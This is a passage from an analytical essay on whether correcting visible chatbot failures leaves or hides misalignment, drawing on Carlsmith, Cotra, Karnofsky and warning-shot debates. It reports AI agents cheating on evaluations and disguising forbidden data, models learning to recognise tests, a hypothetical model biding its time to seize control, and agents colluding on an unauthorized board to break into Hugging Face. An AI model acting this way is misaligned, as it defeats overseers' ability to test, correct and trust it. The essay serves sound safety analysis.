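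The oddest result came from a variant of the sycophancy experiment in which the agents could only try methods that a judge model rated as unusual. The winning method beat the ordinary run on the sycophancy benchmarks, but in the audit the resulting model was barely safer than the untrained one. This happened even though no one had set out to game the benchmarks.

Monitoring caught agents deliberately cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, while others disguised forbidden training data. Only the lucky resubmissions got near the top, and none became a reported result. Chen and colleagues point out that these agents weren't trying very hard to escape detection, so the safeguards haven't been tested against agents that try harder to evade them.

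The team also tried something closer to a commercial product. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model reached an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the released model. That is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the Petri score this time, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent check. As a partial safeguard, the team rejected any method that made the model more likely to notice that it was being tested.

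Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which commercial developers do a great deal of. OpenAI's goblins show how a habit can reappear in a later model after the company has dealt with it in the current one. A general audit can also easily miss a trigger like the coding template unless it happens to include the right kind of input. Dubiński and colleagues could find their triggers because they had written the bad data.

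A company can similarly look for likely cues in its own models' training data. Murray and colleagues built SURF, a tool that uses the structure of post-training data to search for unintended behavior. Outsiders can't do this for ChatGPT or Grok because OpenAI and xAI don't publish the data.

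## The argument that public correction favors hidden misalignment

Before any of these scandals, some writers on AI risk had predicted that correcting a model's visible behavior could leave the cause untouched. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report first written in 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith warned that some corrections would work as band-aids, changing the behavior people had observed but not the system's objectives. For example, a developer who penalizes a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that "would get detected."

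Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) illustrated the idea with a story about a company that corrects every fault it can find and still loses control of its model. Holden Karnofsky's *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* (2023) applied the idea to Sydney. He expected Bing to act less weird over time, but thought changing its behavior might not be enough and "might even provide false reassurance."

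All three had more powerful future systems mainly in mind. For chatbots that offend the public, their worry turns into an argument with three premises and two conclusions:

- Public backlash reaches only the failures that people see and dislike.
- Developers fix mainly what draws backlash.
- Those fixes often miss the cause.
- So most of the failures that survive are unseen.
- So people's trust in a chatbot rises faster than its safety.

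The conclusion about surviving failures doesn't need the premise about causes. If developers fixed every publicized failure perfectly and did nothing else, only the unseen failures would remain. Missing the cause matters because a fix could then hide the fault instead of removing it, which would be worse. The conclusion about trust also needs an assumption that the list leaves out, that people judge a chatbot by the failures they see.

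### Leftover faults, concealed faults and false reassurance

The argument contains three claims that need different evidence. The mildest claim is that fixing visible faults leaves hidden ones behind, which doesn't depend on whether a model wants anything. In Anthropic's reward hacking experiment, for example, ordinary safety training removed the misalignment in chat but not in agentic work.

A much stronger claim is that a fix can turn a visible fault into a hidden one. Carlsmith cites a case from simulated evolution, in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast a population of digital organisms replicated. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and stop replicating there. Ofria then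 randomized the test's inputs to make it harder to recognize. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up replication, so some of them still passed the test. This happened without any planning by the organisms, because the test deleted the mutants it caught and the rest went on to reproduce.

Cotra describes how the same process might go with a model that does plan. An imaginary company, Magma, trains a model called Alex by rewarding whatever human judges approve of. When Magma's researchers notice bad behavior, they add training situations that tempt Alex to repeat it, penalize Alex if it does, and check on new examples that the behavior is gone. Companies already correct their products in broadly this way. Cotra expects it to work in the sense that eventually no test the researchers can set up will show Alex misbehaving.

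But Alex's reward still depends on looking good to the judges. At best, honesty earns as much reward as looking good, and only if deceiving the judges would never increase Alex's reward during training. If Alex tries to seize control too early and fails, the obvious response is a large penalty, which would push it to be more patient next time. Cotra assumed that Magma takes only the simplest precautions as a starting point for discussion, and did not claim that this is realistic.

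New training was the deepest correction companies made after the chatbot scandals, and the only one that could teach a model to hide a fault in this way. Turn limits, output filters, prompt edits and rollbacks involve no training, so a model can't learn to evade them.

Public correction can also hide misbehavior in a cruder way, without the model learning anything. After X introduced restrictions in January 2026, Grok's public account made fewer sexualized edits of real people, but its private interfaces kept making them. Some of the abuse presumably moved to those interfaces, where outsiders couldn't count it.

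Even a fix that partly worked could falsely reassure people. Karnofsky found it disturbing that nobody had clearly explained why Bing behaved as it did. An observer who took its improved behavior as a sign that Microsoft now understood its model would have been wrong. Companies can encourage this mistake by describing a failure narrowly. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, was glad that Microsoft was listening to feedback, but he called it disingenuous to suggest that Bing's failures were "just a matter of tone," in a remark that Mowshowitz reprinted in *AI #1*. A company that defines the problem as tone can declare it solved when the tone improves, even if the chatbot still makes things up.

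### An illustrative count

An example with invented numbers shows how much these claims differ. Suppose a chatbot has 100 faults, of which the public can see 60. The developer's fixes remove 90% of the visible faults and, as a side effect, 10% of the hidden ones. In a second version, a fifth of the 54 visible faults that seemed fixed were only concealed, which moves about 11 into the hidden group.

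| | Before the fixes | After the fixes | After the fixes, with some concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible faults | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| Hidden faults | 40 | 36 | about 47 |
| All faults | 100 | 42 | about 53 |
| Hidden share | 40% | 86% | 89% |

The chatbot's faults fall by 58% without concealment and by 47% with it. But the visible faults fall by 90%, so someone who judges by them would think the chatbot ten times as safe when it is only about twice as safe.

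The jump in the hidden share proves little. If a developer removed every visible fault and half of the hidden ones, the remaining 20 faults would all be hidden, but the chatbot would be much better than in either version of the example. The number of hidden faults is more informative, and a little concealment is enough to raise it. The fixes removed only 4 hidden faults, so if they concealed more than 4 of the 54 (7.4%), the chatbot would have more hidden faults than before.

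With concealment, the fixes remove 54 visible faults and add about 7 hidden ones, so the chatbot becomes more harmful overall only if a hidden fault does about eight times as much damage as a visible one. That ratio seems high for everyday flattery, but it might not be for a model that writes insecure code into important software.

Misplaced trust could also cancel the improvement. If people used the chatbot 2.4 times as much because its visible faults had disappeared, or used it for work 2.4 times as risky, the remaining 42 faults would do as much harm as the original 100. With concealment, a factor of 1.9 would be enough.

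Nobody knows what share of a fault survives outside the ordinary tests in any real chatbot. In the experiments, that share ranged from under 2% after retraining on good examples to as much as 70% in Anthropic's agentic tests.

### Who sees a failure, and what gets fixed

Backlash does miss failures that people don't notice. Most of the students in the debugging experiment couldn't tell that one of their chatbots was confirming their mistakes. But a failure that somebody has noticed can go unfixed too. Deepa Gupta described Sydney's insults on Microsoft's forum eleven weeks before launch, and Allan Brooks told OpenAI's support staff exactly what ChatGPT had done to him. Backlash therefore misses more failures than the premise implies, because a complaint leads to backlash only when enough people pay attention to it.

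However, journalists, campaigners and researchers look for failures that ordinary users would never report, as Reuters did with Grok's image tools and the ADL did with antisemitism. Developers also correct problems that nobody outside has complained about. In its October 2026 account of developing Gemini 4 Argon, Google disclosed that it had accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, although no scandal had prompted it to do so.

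The premise that developers fix what draws backlash therefore describes their priorities, which show in the timing of their fixes. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o three days after its rollout. The company's leaders had been receiving emails since March 2025 from people whom ChatGPT had drawn into strange beliefs, but its main changes for users in distress came in October.

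The argument also omits that the public makes correction harder by complaining when developers remove faults people like. Complaints led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o to paying customers within a day of removing it, and complaints from testers led Microsoft to raise Bing's turn limit within four days. These faults are visible, but they survive because users defend them.

### Fixes that reached the cause

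Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for halting the development of superhuman AI, think that AI companies rarely find the root cause of a failure. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the book's online supplement, they compare the companies with the American aviation authorities. Every plane crash leads to an exhaustive investigation, and fatal accidents stay below one per twenty million flight hours. When an AI misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the bad behavior is rare and perhaps asks it to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares cite sycophancy, which was still a problem in August 2025, and say that nobody can analyze in detail what goes wrong inside these models.

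The premise that fixes often miss the cause is too harsh on some of the companies. OpenAI traced GPT-4o's flattery to an update that had weakened a reward signal, and later traced the goblins in ChatGPT's replies to another reward signal, with figures. Both analyses explain what went wrong in training, though not what changed inside the network. OpenAI then penalized flattery when it trained GPT-5, which by its own count flattered people far less. Google replaced the model that drew diverse German soldiers, and xAI deleted the instructions that its tests had linked to the problem. The premise is still fair, because later models do give in to insistent users and Grok did produce Holocaust denial again, but many fixes addressed at least part of the cause.

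Cotra expects ordinary methods to eliminate most of the faults that embarrass companies, including prejudiced speech and encouragement of self-harm. In Cotra's version of the argument, the danger comes from this success, because a company that has solved its everyday problems feels it is acting responsibly when it releases a model that may still try to take over.

By that standard Grok is a poor illustration. Its offensive posts and images kept coming back, often in public, so nobody could have thought the fixes had worked. Recurrences like these are good evidence that a fix missed the cause, but they are also evidence that it didn't hide the fault. It is therefore a mistake to cite a recurring scandal as proof that correction drives misbehavior out of sight.

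### No sign of hidden goals

Nothing in the chatbot episodes suggests a model with a hidden goal. Karnofsky's best guess was that Bing was "acting out a kind of story it's seen before." He thought its strangeness might be straightforward to fix by adding the kind of training ChatGPT had received, and he saw no risk that Bing itself could cause a global catastrophe. For Carlsmith, the most worrying kind of evidence includes a system that behaves well in testing while planning to seek power once released. To do that, a system needs a fairly sophisticated understanding of itself, of people, and of the difference between testing and release.

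Bing's threats started an argument about whether a model's words are evidence of what it plans to do. Evan Hubinger, who later led the Sleeper Agents experiment, collected many of the threats in the 2023 post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. One person replied that when a language model writes that it is thinking about ways to kill you, this implies nothing about any plan inside the model. Another answered that the sentence has to count as some evidence, because people who aren't trying to kill you very rarely say such things. Others thought that whether the model had a plan would matter less once models could act. If another program carries out whatever the model writes, a model that only imitates a murderer can still kill someone.

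Hubinger raised what he called a scary hypothesis, that Bing ran on a larger model than ChatGPT and that failures like these are harder to remove from larger models. For hostility in chat, the evidence since then mostly contradicts this. OpenAI released GPT-4 a month later, after further training, and neither it nor most of the much more capable chatbots that followed caused a comparable outcry.

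The lack of hidden goals weakens the prediction that correction will teach chatbots to bide their time. It doesn't weaken the claim about leftover faults, and concealment doesn't require goals, as Ofria's organisms show. The finding is also about chatbots, while companies now use the same kinds of models as agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to the summary Cotra posted, they found that the agents had developed a universal cheat. According to METR's August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their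 main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. That is much closer to reward hacking than to a secret plan for power, but ChatGPT users would never have seen this behavior.

### What scandals and early releases bring to light

A scandal can also expose hidden faults. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI began testing for sycophancy, and later for emotional reliance. xAI published its system prompts because of the "white genocide" replies. Outsiders got access to OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack. In the invented count, suppose new tests reveal a third of the 36 remaining hidden faults and the developer removes 90% of those. Hidden faults fall from 36 to 24, and all faults from 42 to about 31. The tests reach three times as many hidden faults as the original fixes did.

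These gains depend on the company keeping the tests and publishing the results. OpenAI has since left sycophancy out of some system cards, and one of the lines xAI blamed for Grok's extremist posts was missing from its published prompts. Still, OpenAI would probably not have started testing for emotional reliance so soon without the public cases.

The case for releasing AI early relies on the same mechanism. People find faults while the systems are still weak, and developers learn to fix them before the stakes rise. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice AI systems developing the wrong goals well before this becomes catastrophic, and will presumably not continue regardless. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI scientist, made the point with a story about playing hide-and-seek with his children. His five-year-old daughter told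 her three-year-old brother to mislead Ng, but whispered so loudly that he overheard. He was sure that if AI ever learned to deceive people deliberately, we would "see it coming from far away."

Carlsmith agrees that warnings are best early, when they are easier to control and leave more time to respond, but doubts that they will be enough. Even after a problem is recognized, some developers will go ahead anyway, for profit or because they think the risk is low. More capable systems will also give fewer warnings, even if no one has made them safer, because they can better predict which misbehavior people will catch.

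There may not be a long phase in which AIs seek power clumsily enough to get caught. An AI that understands why power would be useful may need only a little more understanding to see why it should avoid getting caught. Carlsmith draws a comparison with climate change, where emissions kept rising even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s.

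The disagreement is hard to settle by watching chatbots improve. Cotra points out that researchers who find bad behavior in weaker models and train it out will gradually stop finding any, whether the safety training works or the models learn to anticipate the tests. More of the same tests can't distinguish these two cases. Better evidence would have to come from tests a model has no reason to expect, or from methods that examine its training data or internal workings. A company under public pressure has little reason to pay for these, since ordinary tests are enough to show that it has dealt with the complaint.

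The stakes of early release have also been high for some people, including the girl whose relative allegedly used Grok to make thousands of abusive images of her, and people in mental health crises who talked to ChatGPT for weeks.

### Was Sydney a warning shot?

People in AI safety call an AI failure a "warning shot" if it does limited harm and alerts the world to a greater danger. Some thought Bing had provided one. A 2023 forum post was titled *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*.

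Gwern Branwen, whose theory about Sydney's training had circulated widely, disagreed the following year in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*. He argued that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation." If something terrible happened, people would call it a disaster instead, so anyone who wants to can take a warning shot as proof that the danger was overblown. A weak system's early attempts to manipulate or threaten someone will also look incompetent and even sweet, like a small child's threat to kill a parent. Sydney's threats to report users to the police were funny because it had no way to do so. The developer patches the fault, people make jokes and songs about it, and the next occurrence isn't news.

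Investigators of plane crashes and factory explosions usually find a string of earlier near misses that look like obvious warnings in hindsight. People had learned to live with them because nothing bad had followed, a pattern engineers call normalization of deviance. In August 2024, a year and a half after Microsoft capped Bing's conversations, the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY."

Branwen added that none of Microsoft's patches had fixed anything fundamental. He pointed to the largest base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which had produced some of the most striking imitations of Sydney so far. This conflicts with his earlier diagnosis that Sydney turned hostile because Microsoft had skipped reinforcement learning. If that diagnosis is right, adding reinforcement learning does fix something fundamental, at least for ordinary users. The model can still imitate Sydney, but base models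 had learned to do that from the internet anyway.

One answer to Branwen is to agree in advance on what would count as a warning shot. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* proposes the case of a model caught clearly copying its own weights out of its developer's computers. People who have committed to such a test can't so easily call the event a minor bug afterward. The post concedes that a model able to do this might already have caused a catastrophe in some other way.

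Another forum post, *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, largely agrees with Branwen and concludes that the explaining has to come before a disaster, because a disaster acts as a warning only for people who already understand what it would mean. Past accidents suggest that public reaction depends only loosely on the harm. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania killed no one, but it set off a far bigger backlash than several worse accidents that hardly anyone remembers.

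*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists the conditions an event must meet to bring about effective restraint. It has to happen early enough, make a strong impression, come suddenly, and surprise people. They must also blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and someone must have a suitable policy ready. The post considers possible pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks, and finds it quite plausible that no warning shot will ever produce an adequate response. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, many people would call for more AI in defense.

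The chatbot scandals score poorly on the same checklist. Sydney was sudden, memorable and plainly the work of an AI, but people were eager to try Bing and some users wanted the character back. After Grok praised Hitler, people blamed Musk and a few lines of instructions. Flattery builds up gradually and mostly pleases the person receiving it. The sexualized images did lead to a binding law in Europe, but it bans only that misuse.

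The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence so far against Branwen, because OpenAI did not dismiss it as a bug. The company called the break-in a "warning shot," according to the Los Angeles Times's November 2026 report on California's lawsuit over the attack. Branwen's point about hindsight holds up better. About a month before the attack, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its evaluations more often than any model it had measured, in some cases by extracting hidden tests. That finding looks like a warning to anyone who knows about the July attack.
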